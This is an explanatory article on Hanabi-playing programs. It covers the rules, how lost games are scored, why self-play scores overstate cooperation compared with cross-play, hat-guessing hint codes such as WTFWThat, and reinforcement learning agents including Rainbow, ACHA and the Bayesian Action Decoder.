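# Near-perfect self-play scores in Hanabi and why they mislead as a measure of cooperation

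## Hanabi's rules, its score and what self-play means

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, designed by Antoine Bauza and released in 2010. It won the Spiel des Jahres, the best-known prize for board games, in 2013. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and the team earns a single score of up to 25 points. Since 2015, the best programs written by researchers and hobbyists have scored close to the maximum, as long as the same program plays every seat.

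In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) compared the leading programs of the time. One of them, WTFWThat, averaged 24.89 points in five-player games with four copies of itself. Other programs averaged 20 or more in two-player games with a copy of themselves, but some of those scored essentially zero with a partner from a separate training run, although the rules and the deck were the same. The team did not test WTFWThat with unfamiliar partners, but they assumed it would do equally badly.

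### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player gets five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a game with four or five. Players hold their cards facing outwards and may not look at them. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

On each turn a player must do one of these things:

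- Play a card. If it is the next card its colour's stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team has made a mistake. Either way the player draws a new card. A player may try this with a card they know nothing about.
- Discard a card and draw a new one. This earns the team one hint token.
- Give a hint, which costs one hint token. The player picks a teammate and names one colour or one rank, then points out every card in that teammate's hand that matches. "Your first and third cards are red" is a legal hint. Pointing at only one of two red cards is not.

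The team starts with eight hint tokens, the maximum. Completing a stack earns one back. The team cannot hint when it has no tokens or discard when it has all eight.

The game ends at once if the team completes all five stacks or makes its third mistake. Otherwise it runs until someone draws the last card of the deck, after which every player, including the one who drew it, gets one more turn. The team then scores one point for each card on the stacks.

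Much of the risk in Hanabi comes from discarding. There is only one 5 in each colour, so a team that discards one is certain to lose a point. Discarding both green 2s loses four points, because no higher green card can then be played. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that some shuffles also rule out a perfect score, however well the team plays.

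The rules of *Hanabi* from its German publisher, Abacusspiele, allow a hint that matches no cards, such as "You have no blue cards," but Bard and colleagues forbid it. Under the looser rule, a player can give any teammate any of the ten possible hints (five colours and five ranks), whatever cards that teammate holds. This helps programs that use hints as a code.

### What a hint reveals and what players read into it

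Taken literally, a hint tells a player which of their cards have a given colour or rank, and that the rest do not. A team cannot reach 25 points by using hints this way to identify every card fully. Bard and colleagues calculate the maximum number of hints available to two players who play all 25 cards they need. Each of the other 25 cards can earn at most one hint token when discarded. But when the deck runs out, the two players still hold ten cards between them and have one turn each, so at least eight of those ten never earn a usable token, which leaves at most 17 discards that do. With the eight starting tokens and four for completed stacks (the fifth ends the game), the team has at most 29 hints.

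Larger teams have fewer hints, since more cards are still in players' hands when the game ends. *Hanabi II @ Splash 2023*, a class handout by Lin, Ng and Chia (2023), gives 25 hints for three players by the same count, which yields 22 for five. Identifying a card from the literal content of hints usually takes two, one for its colour and one for its rank. Some hints touch several useful cards at once, but there are still too few to identify all 25 cards needed for a perfect score.

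So players learn more from a hint than its literal content. Bard and colleagues describe a four-player position in which the red stack is empty and one player holds a single red card, a 1. A teammate says "red", which tells the player the card's colour but not its rank. The player can infer that the card is probably playable, because the teammate used a token on it, especially when they could have hinted at another player's playable blue 1 instead. So the player plays the red card.

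Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Suppose a teammate tells Carol that she holds a 2, and she has reason to think it is the white 2, which is playable. It is actually the red 2, and no red 1 is on the table. Bob, whose turn comes before Carol's, sees her card and realizes she is about to make a mistake. He reasons that if the hint was sensible, he must hold the red 1 himself, presumably as his newest card. He plays it without any hint about his own hand, and Carol can then play her red 2, so one hint token gets two cards played.

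For his reasoning to work, Bob has to trust his teammate's competence to some degree and work out which of his cards is the red 1. If the players have agreed that it is the newest one, they are using a convention, which gives an action a meaning beyond the information it reveals under the rules. A simpler example comes from the H-Group, a community that has played Hanabi online since 2016. In H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide*, a hint is normally either a "play clue", which means that a card can be played, or a "save clue", which means that a card should not be discarded. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* gives a rule for identifying the card. If the hint includes the player's oldest card without a previous hint, it is about that card. Otherwise, it is about the leftmost of the cards hinted for the first time.

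Suppose a player is told that two of their cards are red, and neither is the oldest. Under the H-Group's rule, they play the left one. A group that had agreed to play the right one would do just as well, because nothing in the game favours either side. But a player from one group who joined the other would play the wrong card, and the team would be one mistake closer to losing.

Human players know this and plan around it. According to H-Group's *About*, the group's members agree on their conventions at the start of a game. In its beginner's guide, the group asks newcomers to read for an hour before they join. Players on the games site Board Game Arena don't share a single set of conventions, and the site's *Tips hanabi* warns that a game in which people play different conventions "is doomed to fail", so it is better to discuss them first.

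### Two ways to score a lost game

Published averages use one of two rules to score a game that ends on the third mistake. The team gets either zero points, as in the German publisher's rules, or one point for every card it had played. Bauza's English rules sheet, *Hanabi*, has the players "lose the game" at that moment but gives no score. Bard and colleagues use zero, as do Dizdarević and colleagues, while much of the research before 2019 counted the cards.

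The choice of scoring rule hardly matters for a team that rarely loses, but it matters a lot for one that often does. A hypothetical team that scores 20 points in nine games out of ten, and makes its third mistake in the tenth with 14 cards correctly played, averages 18.0 under the zero rule and 19.4 under the rule that counts those cards. A team whose players misread each other's hints might score 20 points in only one game in ten and lose the rest with five cards correctly played. It would average 2.0 under the zero rule and 6.5 under the other, more than three times as much.

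This is why Bard and colleagues found that the rule had a considerable effect in mixed teams, where players misinterpret each other, but expected little effect among copies. It also means that some well-known scores are not directly comparable. The winner of a 2018 Hanabi competition in Maastricht averaged 20.57 points with copies of itself, but the organisers counted the cards in lost games and averaged over team sizes from two to five. A near-zero average under the zero rule mostly reflects how often a team loses outright, and the team may still have played cards successfully in those games.

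Many papers also report the perfect-game rate, the share of games that end with all 25 points. Programs can rank differently on this rate than on average score. In two-player games, the hand-written programs SmartBot and FireFlower averaged 22.99 and 22.56 points respectively, but SmartBot got a perfect score in 29.6% of games and FireFlower in 52.6%. FireFlower's creator had designed it to maximise the chance of a perfect game.

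### Self-play, cross-play and strangers

A policy is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation it could face, where a situation is everything the player has seen and done so far. Two copies of a program use the same policy but have different views of the game. Each sees its partner's cards but not its own, and they can communicate only through their moves, so their high scores don't come from looking at their own cards.

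The self-play score is the average score when copies of one program, or players trained together, fill every seat. "Self-play" is also a training method in which a program improves by playing many games with itself. The two often go together, but a hand-written program with no training also has a self-play score.

The cross-play score is the average when programs trained or written separately share the table. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual definition for two players. Write J(A, B) for the average score when program A takes the first seat and program B the second. Then, in simplified notation:

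- self-play score of A = J(A, A)
- cross-play score of A and B = ½ [J(A, B) + J(B, A)]

Researchers compare several programs by putting the score J for every pairing in a square table. Self-play scores lie on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. If the average is much higher on the diagonal than off it, the programs depend on arbitrary conventions that they formed in training.

A program can score much higher with itself than with a separately trained partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they choose the same lever, and nine of the levers pay 1 point while the tenth pays 0.9. A program that trains with itself settles on one of the nine and gets a perfect 1.0 in self-play. A second program that trains separately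 also settles on one of the nine, most likely a different one, so the pair's expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9 with anyone who reasoned the same way, but training to maximise the self-play score steers them away from that lever because it pays less.

Agents described as "separately" trained often differ little in how they were trained. Researchers commonly run the same code several times from different random starting points and count the resulting agents as separately trained. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this is adequate, using 11 versions of one method that differed in their technical details. Pairs of agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions 4.85, so using the same version made little difference. The test covered only one method and used another cooperative game, Yokai,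 so it is only indirect evidence about Hanabi.

Ad hoc team play means playing with unfamiliar partners, with little or no chance to agree on anything first. The partner may be a person or a program built on quite different principles. Zero-shot coordination is a narrower goal: playing well in the first game with a partner trained independently, usually by the same method. The programs' designers may agree beforehand on how to train them, but not on the conventions that training produces. Hu and colleagues add that work on ad hoc teams usually lets a player learn about its partners during play, whereas in the pure zero-shot case the policy is fixed before the game starts.

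Common knowledge is what all players know, know that the others know, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows. Conventions in Hanabi need something like this. A player can say "red" to mean "play the left card" only if they expect the listener to understand it that way, and the listener can safely act on the hint only if they think the speaker meant it that way. When copies of one program play together, their shared policy determines how hints are meant and understood before the first deal.

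### The two tasks of the Hanabi Challenge

Human players do well both with regular partners and in pick-up games, and Bard and colleagues modelled two research tasks on this. The self-play task is to find a joint policy for all players that earns the highest possible average score. They expected this to be the easier task. They proposed one version limited to 100 million turns of training and one without limits, and asked for scores averaged over at least 1,000 games.

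In the ad hoc task, the program plays with teammates it has never encountered, drawn from a varied pool that its designers did not use in training. It first watches ten games that the teammates played among themselves. It then replaces one of them for a single game, and its memory is cleared before the next trial. In games with three or more players, copies of a single pool member take all the other seats, so that a failure cannot come from two pool members misunderstanding each other. The ten games make the task easier than zero-shot coordination, though the range of possible partners is wider. None of the programs in the paper's ad hoc experiments used those games, so the results show how well fixed policies happened to work together.

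The paper states explicitly that success at self-play does not carry over to play with other partners. A policy with a high self-play score is "of little use if it must be followed exactly by teammates", because good strategies are not unique and a partner may have a different one. Several groups have since worked on ad hoc play with people, but according to Dizdarević and colleagues, the significant progress has come mostly in self-play. They report an average of 24.61 points for SPARTA, a 2019 search method, and still describe ad hoc play, especially with people, as unsolved.

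## Hat-guessing codes: one hint that instructs every player

WTFWThat, the program that averaged 24.89 points in five-player games, chooses each hint mainly for the number it stands for, rather than for what it reveals about the cards it points at. Each of the other four players uses that number to work out something about their own hand. The technique comes from logic puzzles about coloured hats. Cox, De Silva and colleagues applied it to Hanabi in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015), a project that began at a graduate workshop in combinatorics in 2014.

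### The hat puzzle

Five people are each given a red or blue hat at random. Everyone can see the other four hats but not their own. They take turns guessing their own hat's colour aloud. They may agree on a plan beforehand, but once the hats are on they can say nothing except their guesses. If they all guess at random, 2.5 of them will be right on average.

The first person to speak knows nothing about their own hat and will be right half the time whatever the plan. So no plan can average more than 4.5 correct guesses, and one plan reaches that average. In it, the first speaker counts the blue hats on the other four players, then says "blue" if the number is odd and "red" if it is even.

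Everyone else can now work out their own hat colour. Suppose the second person sees exactly one blue hat among the third, fourth and fifth. If the first speaker said "red", the number of blue hats among the other four is even, so the second person's hat must be blue. If the first speaker said "blue", the number is odd and the second person's hat is red. The remaining three reason in the same way.

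The plan also works with more than two colours. Suppose that each hat has a number from 0 to 7. The first speaker adds up the four numbers they can see, divides by 8 and announces the remainder. Mathematicians call this the sum "modulo 8". If c₂ to c₅ are the numbers on the other four hats and g is the announcement, then:

- g = c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ (modulo 8)
- c₂ = g − (c₃ + c₄ + c₅) (modulo 8)

The second line is the second person's calculation. They take the announced number, subtract the three numbers they can see, and add 8 as many times as needed to get a number from 0 to 7, which is their own number. The other listeners do the same with the three hats they see. The method works for any number of players and colours.

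### The recommendation strategy

In Hanabi, a player's hand takes the place of the hat. There are far more than eight possible hands, so the players need a rule that turns any hand into a number from 0 to 7. In the simpler of the two strategies by Cox and colleagues, the number is an instruction to the owner of the hand. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play card 1" through "play card 4", and 4 to 7 mean "discard card 1" through "discard card 4". Card 1 is the one the player has held longest, and a newly drawn card becomes card 4.

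The instruction for a hand is the first of these that applies:

1. Play a 5 that is playable now.
2. Play the playable card with the lowest rank.
3. Discard a dead card, meaning one whose twin is already on the stacks.
4. Discard the card with the highest rank, leaving out any card that is the last remaining copy of its kind.
5. Discard card 1.

If two cards tie, the instruction applies to the one with the lower position number. Everyone except the hand's owner can see the cards, so they can all follow the same list and arrive at the same number.

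The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands, takes the remainder after dividing by 8, and looks up which hint stands for it:

| Number | Hint |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Name a rank to the 1st, 2nd, 3rd or 4th player on the left |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Name a colour to the 1st, 2nd, 3rd or 4th player on the left |

The code depends only on who receives the hint and whether it names a rank or a colour. The particular rank or colour doesn't matter, which keeps the code within the rules. A speaker can't always say "red" to a particular teammate, since that teammate may have no red cards. But every teammate holds at least one card, and the speaker can always name its colour or its rank.

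Cox and colleagues give an example in which the four hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. The sum is 6, so the speaker names a colour to the third player on the left. Taking the hands in that order around the table, each listener decodes the hint like this:

| Listener | Sum of the three hands they see | 6 minus that sum | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 0 | Play card 1 |
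| 2nd | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 | Discard card 1 |
| 3rd | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 | Play card 1 |
| 4th | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 | Play card 3 |

The sum excludes the speaker's own hand, so the listeners leave it out too. The speaker has to wait for someone else's hint to get an instruction.

Each signal is one of eight possibilities, so it carries three bits of information, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Each of the four listeners gets one of eight instructions, which is also three bits, so together they receive twelve. They can do this because each listener sees the other three hands, knows the instructions for them, and uses the signal to work out the missing one. A bystander who couldn't see any of the hands would learn the sum but nothing useful about any single hand.

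The code gives four instructions with one token and one turn, whereas giving them separately would take four of each. A five-player team that reaches 25 points can give at most 22 hints, so its players can receive up to 88 instructions while needing to play only 25 cards.

Many of those instructions are wasted because they are based on the table at the moment of the hint. Suppose two listeners each hold a red 2 and the red stack needs one. Both receive the instruction to play it, and the second to do so makes a mistake. The speaker can foresee this but can't warn them, because the code has no number for "play this unless somebody else already has".

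Cox and colleagues limit the damage with rules about when to obey. A player told to play a card does so if nobody has played a card since the hint. If the team has played one card since then, the player obeys only if the team has made fewer than two mistakes. Otherwise, the player gives a new hint if the team has a hint token left and discards if it doesn't.

In the example above, the first listener plays card 1. The second is instructed to discard, but gives a new hint instead if the team still has a hint token. That hint gives the third and fourth listeners new instructions that account for the first listener's play.

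In simulations, teams using this strategy often made two mistakes but never a third. After two mistakes, players obey an instruction to play only if nobody has played since the hint. The stacks are then as the speaker saw them, so the card is certain to fit. The team never loses a game outright, so its average score is the same under both scoring rules for lost games.

### The information strategy

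The stronger strategy by Cox and colleagues uses the same eight signals and the same sum, but each hand's number now describes a card in that hand, and the player holding it decides how to use the information.

For every card in every hand, the players keep a table of the 25 combinations of colour and rank, and cross out those that are no longer possible. They may use only common knowledge to do this. Suppose Anna holds the yellow 5. The other players can see it and know that none of them has it, but Anna doesn't know that they know, so nobody may cross out the yellow 5 in the shared tables for the other cards. Once a hint lets Anna work out that her card is the yellow 5, they all can. Since the tables depend only on common knowledge, all five players have identical tables, even for their own cards.

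Each hint is about one card in each listener's hand, the one most likely to be playable according to its table. A rough estimate of this likelihood is the number of playable possibilities divided by the number of remaining possibilities, which the program refines by accounting for how many copies of each card there are. All players have the same tables, so the owner knows which card the hint is about without being told.

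The players then divide the remaining possibilities for that card into eight groups, numbered 0 to 7. The number for the hand is the number of the group that contains the actual card. The program forms the groups by three principles:

- All dead cards go into one group, because nobody needs to know exactly which dead card it is.
- As many groups as possible contain a single card, so that the owner often learns the card's exact colour and rank from one hint.
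- No other group contains more than eight cards, so a second hint about the same card always settles what it is.

In an example from the paper, a card could still be any of 16 kinds. Group 0 contains the only dead cards among them, the green, red and white 1s. Groups 1 to 6 contain one card each, all 2s and 3s, and group 7 contains the remaining seven cards, all 4s and 5s. An owner who decodes 5 knows that the card is the green 3, while one who decodes 7 knows only that it is a high card they probably won't need for a while.

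In a second example, the four numbers are 4, 0, 7 and 1, which add up to 12, or 4 modulo 8, so the speaker names a colour to the first player on the left. From this hint, two listeners learn the exact identity of a card, one learns that a card is dead, and one narrows a card down from 16 possibilities to six. Each listener also works out what the others have learned, so all the shared tables stay identical.

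When players decide what to do, they can also use private information. If a player's table allows only the blue 3 and the yellow 5, and they see the yellow 5 in a teammate's hand, they know they have the blue 3. A player who knows they have a playable card plays it. Otherwise, they usually give a hint if there is a token. Without one, they look for a safe discard, preferring a dead card, then a card with a duplicate in someone's hand, then any other card the team can spare. Players never play a card unless they are sure it is playable, so the team never makes a mistake.

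Cox and colleagues simulated a million five-player games with each strategy. The recommendation strategy averaged 23.00 points and reached 25 in 16% of games. The information strategy averaged 24.68 points and reached 25 in 76% of games and 24 in another 18%. A team whose players looked at their own cards averaged 24.87.

Bard and colleagues tested the recommendation strategy under the name HatBot. It averaged 22.56 points and got a perfect score in 14.7% of games. The average is almost half a point below the original result. With a standard error of only 0.06, the gap is unlikely to be chance, so the two programs presumably differ in some detail.

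### Fewer than five players

Neither strategy works unchanged with fewer than five players. The hinter has two signals per listener, which gives eight with four listeners but only six with three, four with two and two with one. A four-card hand needs eight instructions (play or discard each card), and the five-card hands used in two- and three-player games need ten.

Bouzy (2017), in the slides of a talk titled *Hanabi*, gets more signals by changing the rules to allow empty hints, which match no cards. All ten hints are then available for every teammate, so a speaker has 10, 20, 30 or 40 signals in games with two, three, four or five players. With four or five players, there are enough signals to assign one to each of the 25 kinds of card, so a single hint can tell every listener exactly what one of their cards is.

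Bouzy tested both kinds of code over 10,000 games per setting. With the standard number of cards in each hand, the averages were:

| Players | Recommendation code | Information code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 23.5 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

The information code scores very well when there are enough signals for it and badly when there are too few. With five players, it got a perfect score in 81% of games. Bard and colleagues quote higher results for Bouzy's program, an average of 24.92 with 92% perfect games. Besides using the code, that program simulated how the game might continue after each of its options before every move, which took up to ten minutes per game. Its average comes from only 100 games.

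Whether empty hints are allowed depends on the edition of the game. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, reports that the first rules were ambiguous and that in 2010 the game's designer said he hadn't meant to forbid such hints. The official rulebook has forbidden them since 2014 at the latest, although the German publisher's rules allow them. Bouzy's scores therefore come from a more permissive version of the game than the one used in the 2019 benchmark.

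Jeff Wu, who wrote WTFWThat, found more signals without changing the rules. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi*, a blog post by a programmer who translated Wu's program into another programming language, explains how. Wu distinguishes at least three hints for each listener:

- a colour hint that includes the listener's leftmost card
- a rank hint that includes the leftmost card
- a hint that doesn't include the leftmost card

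The speaker can always give the third kind. There are at most three copies of any card, and a hand has at least four cards, so some card in the hand must differ from the leftmost one in colour or rank. The speaker names that card's differing colour or rank. When it is common knowledge that the hand contains both another colour and another rank, the speaker can leave out the leftmost card with either a colour hint or a rank hint, which makes four signals for that listener. A speaker with three listeners therefore has between nine and twelve signals, compared with six in the original code.

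Wu also changed what the numbers mean. For each listener, the program builds a list of questions that the listener would want answered, using only common knowledge so that everyone gets the same list. Some are yes-or-no questions about whether a particular card is playable. The program includes these only if the listener doesn't already know of a playable card. Others are about what a card is, with the possibilities divided into groups as in the information strategy. The program adds questions while there are enough signals to distinguish all the combinations of answers.

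The post illustrates this with a simpler four-player game in which Alice has six signals. Each listener wants to know whether their leftmost card is playable and whether their rightmost card is playable. The four possible combinations of answers are numbered from 0 (neither) to 3 (both). Bob's number is 3, and Carol and Dan each have a 2 (only the leftmost). Alice adds these to get 7, which is 1 modulo 6, so she gives the hint that stands for 1. Bob sees that Carol's and Dan's numbers add up to 4. He subtracts 4 from 1 to get 3 modulo 6, so he knows that both of his cards are playable.

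WTFWThat's scores in the 2019 benchmark appear below next to those of a later version, which Wu ran on 20,000 shuffles for each team size. The later scores come from Ecosyste.ms' copy of Wu's *Simulations of Hanabi strategies*. The numbers of signals are calculated from Wu's figure of three or four signals per listener.

| Players | Signals | Average, 2019 | Perfect games, 2019 | Average, later version | Perfect games, later version |
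|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–4 | 19.45 | 0.28% | 22.52 | 12.6% |
| 3 | 6–8 | 24.20 | 49.1% | 24.79 | 84.5% |
| 4 | 9–12 | 24.83 | 87.2% | 24.94 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 12–16 | 24.89 | 91.5% | 24.92 | 94.0% |

With three or more players, WTFWThat had the highest averages of any program in the benchmark, hand-written or learning. According to Wu, it held the record from March 2016 until December 2019, when researchers at Facebook added search to the same idea.

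### Why the code is weak with two players

With two players, WTFWThat came behind SmartBot and FireFlower, which don't use hat codes. Even the later version only roughly matches FireFlower.

The hat trick saves hints because several players can decode the same signal, each by subtracting the numbers for the hands they see. In a two-player game it loses this advantage, mainly because there is only one listener. The sum is just the number for that player's hand, so one hint gives one player one message, as it would with any other agreed code.

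Bouzy's results suggest that having enough signals for every instruction isn't enough to make the recommendation code strong if each hint delivers only one instruction. When empty hints are allowed, a two-player team has ten signals, exactly the number of instructions that a hand of five cards needs. The code still averaged only 17.8 points with two players, compared with 22.6 with five.

Under the official rules, a two-player team is also short of signals. Wu's code gives it three or four per hint, or at most two bits, and a perfect game allows at most 29 hints, so the code can carry at most 58 bits. A five-player team has at most 22 hints, but each carries up to four bits to each of four listeners, for a total of up to 352 bits. Identifying a card takes about 4.6 bits if all 25 kinds are equally likely, so identifying the 25 cards that the team needs to play takes about 116 bits. The five-player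 team could transmit that three times over, but the two-player team could transmit only half of it.

This comparison is crude, because players don't need to identify every card fully, and hints still have their literal content. A two-player team can learn a lot from that content, especially since one hint may give information about all five of a player's cards. SmartBot carefully tracks what hints have publicly revealed, and in the two-player game this helped more than WTFWThat's code.

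A much simpler code scored about as well as the 2019 version of WTFWThat. Jeff Kaufman (2015), in a blog post also titled *Hanabi*, simulated a two-player convention in which the hint indicates the position of the card to play. "Your 2s are…" means "play your second card", regardless of whether the 2s are useful. Since a player can't mention a rank that the partner doesn't hold, each position can also be signalled by a colour. The program averaged 19.6 points over 10,000 games. But Kaufman reports that games ended with an average of 25.7 unused hint tokens. The official maximum is eight, so his simulation evidently didn't enforce that limit, and the score is not strictly comparable.

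### Which codes people could use

Cox and colleagues think that people could learn the recommendation strategy "with just a little practice" and encourage readers to try it at their next game night. Bard and colleagues agree that people could learn it, although they don't find it very intuitive. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* takes the more sceptical view that people aren't good enough at this kind of mental arithmetic, even for a version in which each listener learns only whether their leftmost card is playable. None of them reports a trial with human players.

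The recommendation strategy seems feasible for a group of patient players. A listener applies the list of five rules to three hands, adds up the three small numbers and subtracts the total from the number of the hint. They have to do this straight away, because the next play may change the numbers. They then have to remember a single instruction and keep track of how many cards the team has played since. The speaker has to work through four hands. Games would be slow, and one wrong sum could lead a player to discard a card that the team needs, but there is very little to memorise.

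In the information strategy, five players with four cards each need 20 tables of 25 entries, and every player has to update all of them after every hint. The players must also agree on which card each hint is about and how the remaining possibilities divide into groups. If one player crosses out a combination that the others have kept, that player may divide the possibilities differently and decode the next hint as a different card. Cox and colleagues concede that the strategy is not easy to carry out in practice, and Bard and colleagues call it impractical for people because of the bookkeeping. WTFWThat builds on the information strategy and has the same problem, and its lists of questions also change from turn to turn.

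Even the easier code requires every player to use the same priority list and table of numbers. In *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018), Canaan, Togelius and colleagues therefore considered hat codes unsuitable for games with people or unfamiliar programs, although they thought the codes were the best method available for a team of identical programs.

Some enthusiasts have tried to make hat codes more efficient. *Hat Guessing with Information*, a set of undated notes on codes for three to five players, points out that not everyone needs an instruction to play. A listener with nothing to play will probably give a hint on their turn, and that hint can tell the players after them what to play. The speaker can then use the rest of the signal to give information about cards the team will need later. The codes in the notes also reserve at least one hint to mean that no coded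 message is available, which neither of Cox and colleagues' strategies does.

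## Learning agents that invent their own signals

People designed the hat codes in advance and wrote them into their programs. In reinforcement learning, the program, called an agent, develops any conventions it uses during training. It starts with the rules of Hanabi and a random policy, plays millions of games with itself, and gradually changes the policy to favour actions that lead to higher scores.

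### Learning from the score alone

Such an agent's policy is a neural network, a large formula with numbers that training can adjust. On each turn, the network takes in what the player can see, such as the teammates' cards, the stacks, the discard pile and the remaining tokens. The software that Bard and colleagues released also supplies what past hints have revealed about the player's own cards, so the agent doesn't have to learn to remember them. The network then outputs a number for each possible action. A two-player game has 20 actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting at any of five colours or five ranks.

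For each action a player could take, Q-learning estimates how many more points the team will score if the player takes that action and then picks the action with the highest estimate on every later turn. The action with the highest estimate is called the "greedy" action. After each turn, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the points the team just scored plus the highest estimate for the next turn.

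In actor-critic methods, the actor gives the probability of taking each action, and the critic predicts how many points are still to come. Training makes the actor's choices in a game more likely if the game goes better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it goes worse.

The players are usually all copies of the same network. In the simplest version, which *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes, each player learns independently, as if the others were part of the game.

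Learning to play the cards in order is a considerable task even without signals. A new agent acts at random and loses almost every game, and under the rule that gives lost games zero points, the team gets no credit for cards it played correctly. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, followed this stage in a simplified two-player game where players see their own cards and don't need hints. Their agents soon learned to play about five cards per game, probably the 1s, but still scored zero because they kept making the third mistake, which loses the game. Scores rose only when the agents learned to play higher cards, at about the same time as they learned to avoid the third mistake. After about 2.5 billion turns, the best of three methods averaged 23.72 points and got a perfect score in 44.5% of games.

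### Why signals are hard to learn

A signal helps only if the partner already understands it. Suppose an agent tries saying "red" to mean "play your newest card". Its partner hasn't learned this and does something else, so the team has used a hint token for little benefit, and the agent learns that the signal was a bad idea. If the partner instead tries playing its newest card whenever it hears "red", that fails too, because the speaker didn't mean that. The convention would help if both adopted it at once, but neither gains by changing alone.

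In the extreme case, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, nobody tries to communicate and nobody listens. Hanabi agents can escape this to some extent because hints also have literal content. But, as Bard and colleagues point out, what a partner can infer from "red" depends on all the situations in which the speaker would say it. An agent that starts to say "red" in one new situation makes the hint less informative in all the others. Agents usually explore by varying one action at a time, which doesn't account for this loss of information.

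Exploration also makes existing signals harder to read. A Q-learning agent typically takes a random action with a small probability ε, so that it can discover better moves. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does to the partner's belief, the probabilities it assigns to the hands it might be holding. By Bayes' rule, the partner should multiply the probability of each hand by the chance that the speaker would have taken the observed action on seeing that hand. If there are U possible actions, this chance is:

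- (1 − ε) + ε/U if the action is the greedy one for that hand
- ε/U if it is not

A partner who sees the speaker's action can normally rule out every hand for which the speaker would have acted differently. But if the speaker sometimes explores by acting at random, any hand could have led to that action, so the partner can't rule out any.

Suppose the exploration rate ε is 10%, the highest Hu and Foerster used, and there are 20 actions. An agent deliberately says "red" only when its partner has a particular kind of hand, which happens 1% of the time. Without exploration, the partner could be certain of having such a hand, but exploration lowers the probability to about 65%, because the other 99% of hands also produce an occasional random "red". A partner that learns from such games will trust the hint less than it should.

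### The 2019 baselines

Bard and colleagues trained two agents for their benchmark. One was Rainbow, a Q-learning agent that combines several improvements researchers had developed for Atari video games. It trained for 100 million turns, which took about a week on one graphics processor. Apart from the hint information in its input, its only memory was of the last action. The team reduced its exploration to zero early in training. Hu and Foerster describe this as a stopgap, because the team had no specific remedy for exploration's effect on signals.

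The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA) had a longer memory and far more training. For each team size, the researchers trained 30 to 50 learners in parallel for 20 billion turns each, adjusting the training settings along the way to favour those of the more successful learners. They estimate that a run with 30 learners took up to 100 years of processor time. Grooten and colleagues prove that no game of Hanabi can last more than 89 turns, so each learner played at least 225 million games.

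The scores below are averages for the best agent of each type, with perfect-game rates in brackets. SmartBot is the hand-written program that uses no hat code.

| Players | Rainbow | ACHA | SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.64 (2.5%) | 22.73 (15.1%) | 22.99 (29.6%) |
| 3 | 18.71 (0.2%) | 20.24 (1.1%) | 23.12 (13.8%) |
| 4 | 18.00 (0%) | 21.57 (2.4%) | 22.19 (2.1%) |
| 5 | 15.26 (0%) | 16.80 (0%) | 20.25 (0.004%) |

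With three or more players, both agents averaged lower scores than every hand-written program in the benchmark. ACHA came close to FireFlower's average of 21.78 with four players, but with five it was about eight points behind WTFWThat.

More training would probably not have closed the gap. When the researchers ran 50 two-player ACHA learners independently, without passing settings between them, about a third got stuck below 15 points. These learners had reached policies that small changes would not improve, although very different policies would have scored much higher.

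### The Bayesian Action Decoder

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) deals with both problems by having the agent explore whole plans instead of single actions. A plan, which the paper calls a "deterministic partial policy", lists what the current player will do for every hand they might see. It is partial because it covers only the current turn, and deterministic because it gives exactly one action for each hand.

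For example, the plan might be to say "red" if the partner has a red card and the partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise to discard one's own oldest card. Both players know the plan, but only the acting player can see the partner's hand and look up the action. If the acting player says "red", the partner knows their newest card is playable.

A turn goes as follows:

1. All players start from the same public belief, which gives the probabilities of the hidden cards based only on common knowledge. It plays the same role as the shared tables in the information strategy for hat codes.
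2. The network uses the public belief to choose a plan. The choice involves some randomness, but the players have agreed on a random seed before the game, so each of them calculates the same plan independently.
3. The player whose turn it is looks at the partner's hand and takes the action that the plan lists for it.
4. Everyone updates the public belief. Hands for which the plan lists a different action get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the remaining hands increase in proportion.

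The agent tries out a new signal by choosing a new plan. Its partner also knows the plan, so it reads the signal correctly the first time. Exploration no longer makes an action's meaning ambiguous, because the plan determines the action.

The exact calculation is too large for Hanabi, because two players can have about 62 trillion combinations of hands at the start of a game. The agent instead keeps separate probabilities for each card and estimates the update from a sample of hands, 3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final test. To update the probability that a card is the green 2, for instance, it takes the sampled hands in which that card is the green 2 and calculates the share of them for which the plan lists the observed action.

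The decoder's Hanabi tests were all two-player games. Its own paper reports an average score of 24.17 points, while "The Hanabi Challenge" reports 23.92.

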